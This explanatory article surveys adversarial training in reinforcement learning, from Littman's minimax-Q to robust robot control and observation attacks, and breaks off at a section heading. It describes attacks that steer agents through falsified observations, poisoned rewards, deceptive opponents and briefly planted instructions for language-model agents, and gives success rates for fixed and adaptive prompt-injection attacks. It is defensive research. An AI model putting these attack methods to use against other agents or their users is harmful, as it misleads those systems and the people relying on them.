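# Training Learning Agents Against Manipulators: How Adversary-Trained Agents Differ from Naive Ones

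## How a learning agent can be misled through its inputs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The method has produced champion players of Go and chess, and engineers now apply it to driving, manufacturing and healthcare. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites these three fields to explain why the method's security matters.

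A learning agent knows the world only through what it observes, what other parties tell it and the reward it receives, so anyone who can bias these inputs can steer it. An adversary is a party that acts to lower the agent's reward or steer its behaviour, and a manipulator is an adversary that does so through the agent's inputs. A naive agent is unprepared for a manipulator, either because it trained without an adversary or because it treats the adversary as an ordinary part of its environment. An adversary-trained agent has learned with an adversary working against it. Since 1994, researchers have been asking how much better adversary-trained agents perform, what drawbacks the training has, and whether the advantage lasts when the manipulator changes its methods.

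### The learning loop, and what changes when others join it

At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim as finding a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most authors discount later rewards, so the agent maximises the expectation of $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where $\gamma$ is a little below 1.

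Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the agent tries every action in every state often enough, the estimates become correct, and the agent only has to pick the action with the highest estimate.

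That guarantee holds in a Markov decision process, a world where the probabilities of moving between states and the rule for giving reward are fixed. In the partially observable version, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, and much manipulation exploits differences between the observation and the state itself.

A Markov game puts several agents into this picture. Each has its own actions and its own reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. From the seat of agent $i$ the world still looks like a single-agent problem, with transition probabilities

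$$T_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for everybody else's actions. The other agents' policies sit inside the formula. When they change, the agent's world changes, although the rules of the environment are the same as before. An agent can ignore this, Murphy notes, and treat the others as unmodelled noise. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called the single-agent view solipsistic: other agents can only be part of the environment, and so their behaviour has to be fixed.

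That assumption is often harmless, but it fails against an adversary. Random sensor errors fall on important and unimportant moments alike, whereas an adversary can save its interference for the moments when a mistake would do the most damage. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) draws this point from work by Lin and colleagues, who found that small disturbances at critical decision points were enough to lead an agent into a bad course of action, so the timing of an attack mattered as much as its size.

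### Channels of manipulation

Wu and colleagues sort attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policies. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more generally allows an attacker to act on any component of the decision process. An attacker who overrides the agent's actions or rewrites its parameters does not need to mislead it. A manipulator biases the agent's inputs without directly changing its actions or parameters.

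The most direct way to mislead a learning agent is to alter its observations, for example by making small changes to the pixels of a camera image. The world itself stays the same, but the agent picks an action suited to a state it is not in.

A message can mislead an agent even when the agent perceives it accurately, as with a false report from a teammate or a bad recommendation from an adviser. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) attacks the communications between agents. For an agent built on a language model, the message can be an instruction that somebody has planted in a document the agent reads. Cleaning up the sensors doesn't prevent any of this.

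An adversary can also mislead an agent through its visible behaviour alone. It tampers with nothing and makes only legal moves, but it chooses moves that draw bad responses from the agent watching. Gleave and colleagues, whose work the medical-questionnaire paper summarises, showed that this works even when the victim, the agent the adversary learns to exploit, has trained against copies of itself (self-play). This is hard to guard against because every observation the victim receives is true.

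Biased feedback harms an agent while it is learning. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an attacker that sits between the agents and the environment and can replace each reward before it arrives. The agent's learning rule still works as designed, but on false data, and what it learns can persist after the attacker is gone. The effort required depends on the setting but can be modest. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that, at least when the agent stores its estimates in a table, installs a harmful policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

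An attacker can influence an agent's rewards through another agent's behavior. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker controls a second agent in the victim's environment. The victim's reward depends on what both agents do, so the second agent's behavior during training shapes what the victim learns without the attacker changing the reward signal directly.

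### What "aware of the adversary" can mean

Authors describe agents as aware of an adversary when they mean quite different things, and the claims that follow from each are different too.

"Adversary-trained" often means only that the agent met an adversary in training. Training usually adds an attacker that disturbs the situations the agent encounters, and the agent learns to earn reward under those disturbances. The trained agent need not represent the attacker. It may just have learned more cautious habits, which it will show whether or not an attacker is present. Those habits can therefore affect clean performance, meaning how well the agent does without an adversary.

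An agent may instead hold an explicit belief that an adversary is or may be there. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, build this into Q-learning. Their agent keeps estimates $Q(s,a,b)$ with an extra slot $b$ for the adversary's action, together with a probability $p(b\mid s)$ for each thing the adversary might do. It then chooses the action with the best average,

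$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_b p(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b).$$

A learning agent can estimate the probabilities of an adversary's actions by counting its past actions, making assumptions about how it reasons, or using a weighted mixture of possible adversaries. In air combat, for example, a pilot's reward depends on an enemy pilot whose appetite for risk she has to infer from his manoeuvres. In a small two-player game in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a learner with no model of its opponent converged badly, while one that estimated the opponent's actions from past frequencies reached the equilibrium that suited it best. However, a defender usually does not know what type of opponent it faces (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020), so its estimates may be wrong if it has not considered the right type.

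In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) study teams in which any member might be hostile. They compare *ex ante* policies, which rely on a fixed prior probability that a given ally is an adversary, with *ex interim* policies, which update that probability as the ally acts. They prove that in the long run the updating policy does at least as well against a worst-case adversary, if the number of types is finite and the prior rules none of them out. The proof depends on the belief converging to the truth, which may take too long for an agent under attack.

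Recognising a manipulator as it acts is harder still. An agent that predicts others by modelling how they think cannot represent a deceiver that reasons one level deeper, by modelling the agent's own model of others. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) accept that the shallower agent cannot work out what the deceiver is doing. The agent can still notice that the deceiver's behaviour fits none of its expectations. Their agent checks for such mismatches and, when it finds one, stops trusting its model of the other party and switches to a defensive policy.

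Simulations tested this alarm in the repeated ultimatum game, where a sender proposes how to split some money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. A receiver that starts rejecting offers loses money in the short run, but its rejections also cost a manipulative sender money, and deeper-thinking senders gained less from manipulation in the simulations. A deceiver that knows about the alarm can still plan around it, though with less freedom than it would have without the alarm. An alarm that is too sensitive will detect deception where there is none.

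### Why a defence needs a fresh adversary

Game theory provides a way to measure how vulnerable a policy is. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent, and an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that every finite Markov game with discounted rewards has at least one equilibrium, though it may have several. In the two-player zero-sum case, all equilibria give a player the same value $v^*$, the most that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

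Exploitability measures how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of that guarantee when it meets its best response $b(\pi)$:

$$\delta(\pi)=v^*-v(\pi,b(\pi)).$$

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average exploitability over the two player positions. In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the guaranteed value is 0. A player that always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. One that chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly loses an average of 0.25 points per round to paper. Only a player that chooses all three with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

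Finding an exact best response requires searching the whole game, which is impractical in large games. An opponent can approximate one more easily once the agent's policy stops changing, because the policy is then part of the opponent's environment and exploiting it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Attackers can use this method, and so can testers, who freeze the defended agent and train a new opponent, called a fresh adversary, against it. A fixed adversary, by contrast, has a strategy that does not respond to the defence.

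A learning agent can beat one opponent almost every time and still lose to another trained to exploit it. Littman used ordinary Q-learning to train two players in a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid, one against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a second Q-learner. Against the random opponent, they won 99.4% and 99.5% of completed games. Littman then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it, and both players' scores fell to 0.0%. They failed because Q-learning produces a deterministic policy, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect block. Results against a third, hand-built opponent were mixed, with one player winning 76.3% of the time and the other 26.1%. Littman attributed the better result to luck.

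Head-to-head scores can also show that an agent is weak but understate how weak it is. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a trained agent against a strong poker-solving algorithm, and the agent lost by 0.72 per game. A best response, the strategy that wins the most against the agent, would have won about 2.4 per game. This made the agent slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random.

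Newly trained adversaries can also show an agent's progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained new opponents against successive versions of Solly, a Liar's Poker agent. These opponents earned about 1.0 per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against later versions.

The same gap appears in current language-model agents. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attack templates with attacks adapted to each defence. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. Some defences that performed best against the templates let through up to half of the adaptive attacks.

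The fixed test is still useful because it shows whether the agent learned to handle the adversary it trained against, and it tests every defence in the same way. The gap between the fixed score and the fresh one indicates how much of the defence was specific to that adversary. A good fresh score calls for some caution, since a challenger may fail just because it learned badly. Against a poker player that always calls, the learned best response of Timbers and colleagues found only 69% of the known weakness.

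### Two doors

A small made-up example includes most of these difficulties. A prize lies behind one of two doors, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the right one. The agent has its own clue, which is right 60% of the time, and an adviser. The adviser is a liar who is always wrong with probability $q$, and is otherwise honest and right 90% of the time. The agent cannot tell which kind of adviser it has. The clue's errors are independent of the adviser's.

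Averaged over both kinds of adviser, the agent's chances of finding the prize are:

- $0.9(1-q)$ if it follows the advice
- $0.6$ if it uses its own clue
- $0.1(1-q)+q=0.1+0.9q$ if it inverts the advice, opening the door the adviser did not name

The agent could also do the opposite of its own clue, but this wins only 40% of the time, so following the clue is always better. Any other way of combining the clue with the advice is equivalent to one of these four rules or a random mixture of them.

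Following the advice beats using the clue when $0.9(1-q)>0.6$, which means $q<1/3$. Inverting the advice beats using the clue when $0.1+0.9q>0.6$, which means $q>5/9$. A learner that trains for long enough at a given $q$ will therefore follow the advice when $q$ is below 1/3, use its own clue when $q$ is between 1/3 and 5/9, and invert the advice when $q$ is above 5/9.

Training with the liar helps the agent. When $q=0.7$, a naive agent that trained only with honest advisers follows the advice and finds the prize 27% of the time. An agent that trained at $q=0.7$ inverts the advice and finds the prize 73% of the time.

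Now let the adversary change. A manipulator that learns it is facing an inverter can simply start telling the truth.

| Agent's rule | Honest adviser | Liar | Manipulator that switches to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Use its own clue | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Invert the advice | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The inverter has overfitted to one strategy: it has a perfect record against the adversary it trained with but gets nothing from the new one. It is also nearly useless with honest advisers, so it has lost most of its clean performance. If the adviser is certain to be a manipulator and can choose when to lie, the most an agent can guarantee is 0.6, which it achieves by using its own clue. A worst-case (minimax) objective would select this rule, which has an exploitability of 0, while the follower and the inverter each have an exploitability of 0.6. Training with more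 adversary does not always make an agent safer. A learner at $q=0.5$ ends up with the unexploitable rule, but a learner at $q=0.7$ overshoots it and becomes exploitable.

An agent that relies on its own clue also gives up the 0.3 that an honest adviser would have added. It might recover that by learning whether the adviser is a liar, if the game lasts many rounds with the same adviser and the agent sees each result. When the initial probability of a liar is $q=0.2$, following the advice is best. If the first piece of advice is wrong, Bayes' rule raises that probability to $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times0.1)$, about 0.71, and the agent should switch to inverting the advice. If the first piece is right, the probability drops to zero, because liars of this type are never right.

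A manipulator can exploit this by telling the truth once and lying from then on. The agent's beliefs don't include this kind of adviser, so it keeps following the advice to the wrong door. An alarm of the kind that Alon and colleagues propose would help. It could go off after five wrong answers in a row, which an honest adviser gives in only one of every 100,000 runs of five. The agent could then fall back on its own clue without understanding what it is facing. A manipulator that knows where the alarm is set can still lie rarely enough to avoid triggering it, but the agent then loses far fewer prizes than it would without the alarm.

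## Training against a worst-case opponent, from 1994

A short calculation gives the safe rule in the two-door game, but in a larger game the agent has to learn it from play. Littman proposed a way to do this in 1994.

### Minimax-Q

Littman's method, minimax-Q, keeps estimates $Q(s,a,o)$ with an extra slot $o$ for the opponent's action. The opponent-aware agent of Gallego and colleagues has the same slot and averages over what the opponent will probably do. Minimax-Q assumes the most damaging action instead. The value of a state is

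$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

The agent chooses a probability for each of its actions so that the opponent's most harmful reply does as little harm as possible. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. It then solves a small linear program to update its probabilities.

The probabilities matter in Littman's soccer game because both players choose their moves at the same time, and a player who tries to enter an occupied square loses the ball to the player standing there. A good defender would always stop a predictable attacker, but an attacker who chooses at random between waiting and sidestepping will sometimes get through.

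Littman trained two minimax-Q players for a million steps each, then froze them and trained a challenger against each. The minimax-Q players won 35.0% and 37.5% of completed games, while the ordinary Q-learners had won none. A perfect minimax player would have won about half, so a million steps was not enough to learn perfect play.

The minimax players' safer style was also slower. Against an opponent that moved at random, every player won more than 99% of its completed games. But the Q-learner that had trained on this opponent completed 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, while the minimax players completed 6,500 and 7,200, so it scored over 50% more goals than either of them.

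In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman reports that he and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that minimax-Q converges. The proof does not help much if the training opponent keeps play in a small part of the game, because the agent may then play very badly everywhere else. Critics asked why the agent should stop learning after training, since one that kept learning could drop a habit as soon as an opponent began to exploit it. Littman had already recognized in 1994 that an opponent could teach such an agent a bad policy and then take advantage of it.

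Minimax-Q treats every other player as an enemy. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, relaxed this by labeling each of the other players as a friend or a foe. The agent expects a foe to choose the action that is worst for the agent, as in minimax-Q, and a friend to choose the one that is best. When the only other player is a friend, the value of a state is therefore $\max_{a,o}Q(s,a,o)$. The method does not learn the labels, so someone has to supply them.

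### A disturber from control theory

Control engineers had reached a similar idea for a different reason. They design a controller using a model of a machine, and the real machine always differs somewhat from the model. In $H_\infty$ control, they treat this difference as a disturbance and look for a controller that copes with the worst one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2000) brought this approach into reinforcement learning. It pointed out that modelling errors can be strongly correlated, so treating them as random noise may be wrong. For example, if a pendulum is heavier than the model assumes, the error pulls the same way every time the pendulum passes through the same position.

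Their system has an actor, which applies a control force $u$, and a disturber, which applies a force $w$. Both learn from the same signal,

$$q=r(x,u)+c\,\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the state of the machine. The actor tries to make the total of $q$ large and the disturber tries to make it small. The second term charges the disturber for the force it uses, so a high price $c$ produces a gentle disturber. If $c$ is too low, no suitable controller exists.

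Morimoto and Doya trained two controllers to swing a 1 kg pendulum upright, one this way and the other by standard reinforcement learning. When they then tripled the pendulum's weight and raised the friction thirtyfold, only the robust controller still got it upright. The standard controller had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum, so the robust controller again did somewhat worse under normal conditions.

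Without the charge for force, this is the objective that most later work uses:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\nu$ is the adversary's, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are their actions. The adversary in this line of work pushes the agent but does not alter its observations. From 2017 on, researchers also studied adversaries that could only alter observations.

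### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks controlling simulated robots. They argued that it is hopeless to list every way a real robot might differ from its simulation, but that many of the differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion wherever the robot touches the ground. A robot that has learned to withstand an opponent's well-chosen pushes should therefore cope better with a slippery floor or a heavier body.

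The robot drives its own joints. The adversary pushes from outside, at points that the designers chose as weak spots: the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a two-legged walker, the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah", and the centre of a swimmer or of a pendulum balanced on a cart. The two learn in turns:

1. Both networks start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's parameters stay fixed while the robot practises under its pushes and learns to earn more reward.
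3. The robot's parameters stay fixed while the adversary practises on it. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 100 times for the pendulum and 500 times for the other robots.

A cap on the adversary's force limits how bad the worst case can get. With a cap of zero, training is ordinary, and with a very high cap, the robot can never succeed.

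The adversary learned some subtle tactics. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up to stay under the pole and risked running off the end of its track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, since the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without. This time, training with an adversary hardly reduced performance when the policies were tested without one. The best adversary-trained half-cheetah scored 5,444, against 5,093 for the best naive one, and the best walker scored 5,854, against 5,418. The adversary-trained hopper and swimmer did about 1% worse than their naive counterparts, and the pendulum did equally well.

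Pinto and colleagues next froze the policies and trained a new adversary against each. The adversary-trained robots outscored the naive ones, but they had already trained against this kind of attack, since the new adversaries pushed at the same points as the old ones. The adversary-trained robots also did better when the researchers changed the torso's mass or the floor's friction. The naive robots' scores fell sharply when friction differed from its training value.

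That last advantage did not always hold. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained robots against a single adversary of a slightly different type. It added its own signal, at up to a quarter of full strength, to the robot's motor commands. When mass and friction were changed, their hopper scored 7% lower than a naive hopper. They suspect that the 2017 results were better because the pushing points were picked by hand.

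### How taking turns goes wrong

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. In a toy version, let $x$ be how far the robot leans north and $w$ the strength of the wind from the north, both between −1 and 1, with negative values meaning south. The robot scores $xw$, which is positive when it leans into the wind. The safe policy is to stay upright, $x=0$, because no wind can then hurt it.

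Training the robot and the adversary in turns doesn't find this policy. If the wind starts in the north, the robot learns to lean fully north. The adversary's best reply is a full south wind, so the robot learns to lean fully south, and the cycle repeats forever. Whenever training stops, the robot is left leaning one way and scores −1 against a new adversary that blows from the other side. The agent in the two-door game that learned to invert all advice has the same weakness. A real robot that kept leaning after the wind dropped might also fall over.

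Adding randomness to the adversary doesn't help much. The usual neural-network policy picks one preferred action and varies its choices around it in a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot can counter the preferred action, and if it is wide, the gusts cancel out on average. Either way, the robot doesn't learn that a strong, steady wind may come from the left or the right. Minimax-Q avoids this problem by directly solving the small game in each state, which is impractical for a robot with continuous movements.

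Training can also stall. Littman warned in 1994 that two Q-learners may "lock up", each settling into habits that suit the other's, after which neither improves. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training also stalls when the adversary is too strong. Many of the states recorded during training showed a simulated walker with a low torso and almost no forward speed, and a robot learns very little about walking while it is on the floor.

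The adversary can distort the robot's value estimates too. Many current algorithms keep two estimates of each action's value and use the lower one to avoid overestimating the action. Attacks widen the gap between the two estimates, so the lower one becomes far too low and the robot undervalues good actions.

### Several adversaries at once

As a fix, Vinitsky and colleagues propose training against a population of adversaries, an idea they take from research on multi-player games. At the start of each episode, the program picks one adversary at random. The agent learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it plays in. If the robot starts leaning north to beat one adversary, another can do better by blowing from the south, so the robot eventually has to prepare for both. Only the random starting parameters and the randomness of training make the adversaries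 differ.

To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own and extremely badly against those from other runs. Agents trained with three did about equally well against all of them. This is a milder test than a fresh adversary, since the swapped adversaries had learned to beat somebody else. Three adversaries sharing the same amount of practice might also each be weaker than one. The results under changed physics are some evidence that the robustness was real:

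| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, changed mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out tests | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, changed mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, held-out tests | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, changed mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
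| Ant, held-out tests | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The figures are average rewards over ten training runs. In the held-out tests, different parts of the robot's body have unusually high or low friction. "Random physics" is domain randomisation, a rival method that varies mass and friction at random during training instead of using an adversary. Here, its agents trained on exactly the range used in each robot's first test.

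Training against a population of adversaries helped the hopper a lot and the half-cheetah moderately, but gave the ant almost nothing beyond what one adversary did. Random physics was the best method for the hopper and the ant but by far the worst for the half-cheetah, which became good at low friction but not across the rest of the range. The hopper's held-out score peaked at three adversaries and then generally declined, perhaps because each adversary got less practice. Vinitsky and colleagues admit they have no good theory of why a population works.

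### A gentler adversary

Other fixes keep a single adversary but restrain it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues list several from after 2017, including adding noise to help the learners escape poor solutions and using curricula that gradually strengthen the adversary. Their method, RACER, makes two changes to training.

The first change makes the adversary's reward $-(r_p+R(s))$, where $r_p$ is the robot's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close the robot is to disaster. $R(s)$ grows when, for example, the torso drops below a set height. The adversary therefore loses reward while the robot is close to falling, and learns to push hard only when the robot is steady enough to learn from the push. On a walking task, this produced higher and more consistent returns than ignoring the risk. Attacking harder in risky states, as a pure worst-case adversary might, badly disrupted training.

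The second change adds a penalty when the robot's two value estimates disagree too much. The penalty scales with the size of the estimates, so that one setting can work for several tasks.

For their hardest test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues froze each trained robot and trained a new adversary against it. The scores are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cart-pole |
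|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Adversarial RL (2017) | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Added noise (MixedNE-LD) | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| Hand-made curriculum (CAT) | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| Adaptive curriculum (QARL) | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on all four tasks. It beats the 2017 method by about 16% on the walker and the cheetah and by 24% on the hopper, with no real difference on the cart-pole. With only five runs and such wide spreads, the hopper result in particular could easily be luck. More surprisingly, the original method has a higher average against fresh adversaries than two methods meant to improve on it, on all four tasks.

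Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained a naive robot but tested it only without an adversary, where it scored 261, 119, 275 and 498.5. RACER's robots did at least as well while under attack, which is encouraging, but the table doesn't show how much an attack would have lowered the naive robot's scores.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. A separate test varied the weight on the disagreement penalty. A weight of 0.0001 beat no penalty on every task, 0.001 did worse than no penalty on every task, and 0.01 did better again. That pattern is hard to explain except as noise.

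### What pessimism costs

Even if training always found the best policy against a worst-case opponent, that policy could be poor for an agent that sometimes meets a helper. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small environment that separates the cases. An agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In another, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to open. In a third, the reward is placed at random.

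The agent should stick to one box with the friend but choose at random with the foe, who can exploit any habit. A pessimistic agent that tosses a coin in every room finds the reward half the time wherever it is, so it gets only half of what the friend offers. An agent that mistakes the foe for a friend and sticks to one box gets almost nothing. This can happen in friend-or-foe learning when somebody supplies the wrong label. If the agent can't tell the two apart and meets the foe with probability $p$, sticking to one box earns about $1-p$, so tossing a coin is better only when $p$ is above one half.

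Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned a partly random policy and came close to the best possible result in all three rooms. Rainbow did well with the friend but had trouble with the foe. It learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move took it towards a box. This stopped working when the exploration rate dropped to 1%. Each agent trained in one room at a time, so neither had to work out whom it was dealing with.

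Minimising regret is a less pessimistic objective. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned in a situation and the most it could have earned there, and a minimax-regret agent makes its largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\;\big[\,V^*(\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\,\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the situation, $V(\pi,\theta)$ is what the policy earns in it and $V^*(\theta)$ is the best possible result. An adversary that earns regret gains nothing by making a task impossible, because nobody could have done well at it. This removes the reason to keep a robot pinned to the floor.

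The friend and the foe show how the two objectives differ. Suppose the agent opens its favourite box with probability $f$, at least one half, and both the friend and the foe know which box that is. The agent earns $f$ with the friend, where the best possible is 1, and $1-f$ with the foe, where the best possible is one half. Its regret is therefore $1-f$ with the friend and $f-\tfrac12$ with the foe. Setting $f=\tfrac34$ minimizes the larger regret, making both equal to one quarter.

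| Policy | With the friend | With the foe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick to one box | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin (best worst case) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Favour one box, 3 to 1 (least regret) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The regret minimiser earns half as much as the coin-tosser with the foe and 50% more with the friend. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the agent meets each one and how much a loss matters. It isn't worthwhile for an agent that mostly meets foes. Regret is also harder to compute than reward, since $V^*(\theta)$ is usually unknown. A designer can estimate regret by training a second agent on the same situation and measuring the gap between the two agents' scores, but if the second agent is weak too, the estimate will miss failures that they share.

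## Falsified observations, from 2017

An attacker who can reach a robot's camera or sensor readings can falsify what it observes instead of pushing its body. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried this on naive agents that had learned four Atari games from the screen. Each agent saw the last four frames as 84-by-84 grids of pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack came from research on image classifiers. For every pixel, it works out whether brightening or darkening would make the agent's preferred action less likely, then moves the pixel a tiny distance $\epsilon$ that way:

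$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is large when the agent gives its preferred action a low probability. With $\epsilon=0.001$, agents often lost half their score or more. Brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image moves in steps of about 0.004, so saving the falsified frame as a normal picture would have erased the change.

The attack did even more damage when it could concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently fooled a Pong agent with very small changes.

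Hiding an agent's network from the attacker protects the agent only partly. Huang and colleagues computed false frames using one agent's network and showed them to another agent that had learned the same game. The attack was weaker than one computed from the target's own network, but in most games it still lowered scores significantly, even when the two agents had learned by different algorithms.

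### A decision process with a false state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation a formal definition, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step goes as follows:

1. The world is in state $s$.
2. The adversary picks a false state $\hat{s}=\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$.
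3. The agent sees only $\hat{s}$ and draws its action $a$ from $\pi(a\mid\hat{s})$.
4. The reward and the next state depend on $a$ and the true state $s$.

The allowed set usually contains every observation that differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon$ in each measurement. Some limit is necessary because an unrestricted adversary could show the same observation forever, and no agent can learn much from that.

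In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is the best choice in every state. This can fail when an adversary falsifies observations. Zhang and colleagues built a world with three states in which the adversary can make each state look like one that calls for a different action. The policy that is best without an adversary then earns no reward. A policy that picks its actions at random still earns some, because it ignores its observations and the adversary can't hurt it. They also proved that sometimes no policy, deterministic or random, is best in every state, since protecting one state means giving up value in another.

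### Why attacking is easier than defending

A frozen agent is part of its opponent's environment, and this holds for falsified observations too. The adversary sees the true state $s$, its "action" is the false state $\hat{s}$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The next state follows the probabilities

$$\hat{p}(s'\mid s,\hat{s})=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat{s})\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

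This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the strongest attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this result into a practical attack. Its adversary only has to watch the agent act and doesn't need access to the agent's parameters.

A learned adversary can also plan ahead. The 2017 attack targets only the current action, whereas a learned adversary can accept a step that does no immediate harm if it leads to a worse outcome for the agent later. The strongest earlier attack on a simulated four-legged "ant" left it almost stationary, with a score of 268. The learned adversary made it run backwards, with a score of −872.

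When the adversary is fixed and the agent learns, the agent faces a partially observable problem, because several true states can produce the same false observation. Memory helps because an agent that remembers where it was and which way it moved can rule out some of the places it might be now. In a small grid with a goal and some traps, an adversary that could report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position repeatedly drove a memoryless agent into a trap. A policy with eight memory states got nearly perfect reward against the same fixed adversary, but this result does not cover a new adversary.

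McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the attacker has a large advantage over the defender. They split each time step into four moments at which an attacker might interfere: when the state arises, when the agent observes it, when the agent acts and when the reward arrives. The attacker's problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process, with four small steps for each original one and a discount of $\gamma^{1/4}$ per small step. An attacker can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the world and the agent's policy.

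The defender has to choose a policy that does well against the attack it will provoke. If the attacker can falsify observations, even finding an approximate answer is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works in every case. Without observation attacks, McMahan and colleagues could compute the best memoryless defences efficiently. Observation attacks make the problem harder mostly because the attacker sees the true state and the defender doesn't.

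### Smoother actions or a sparring partner

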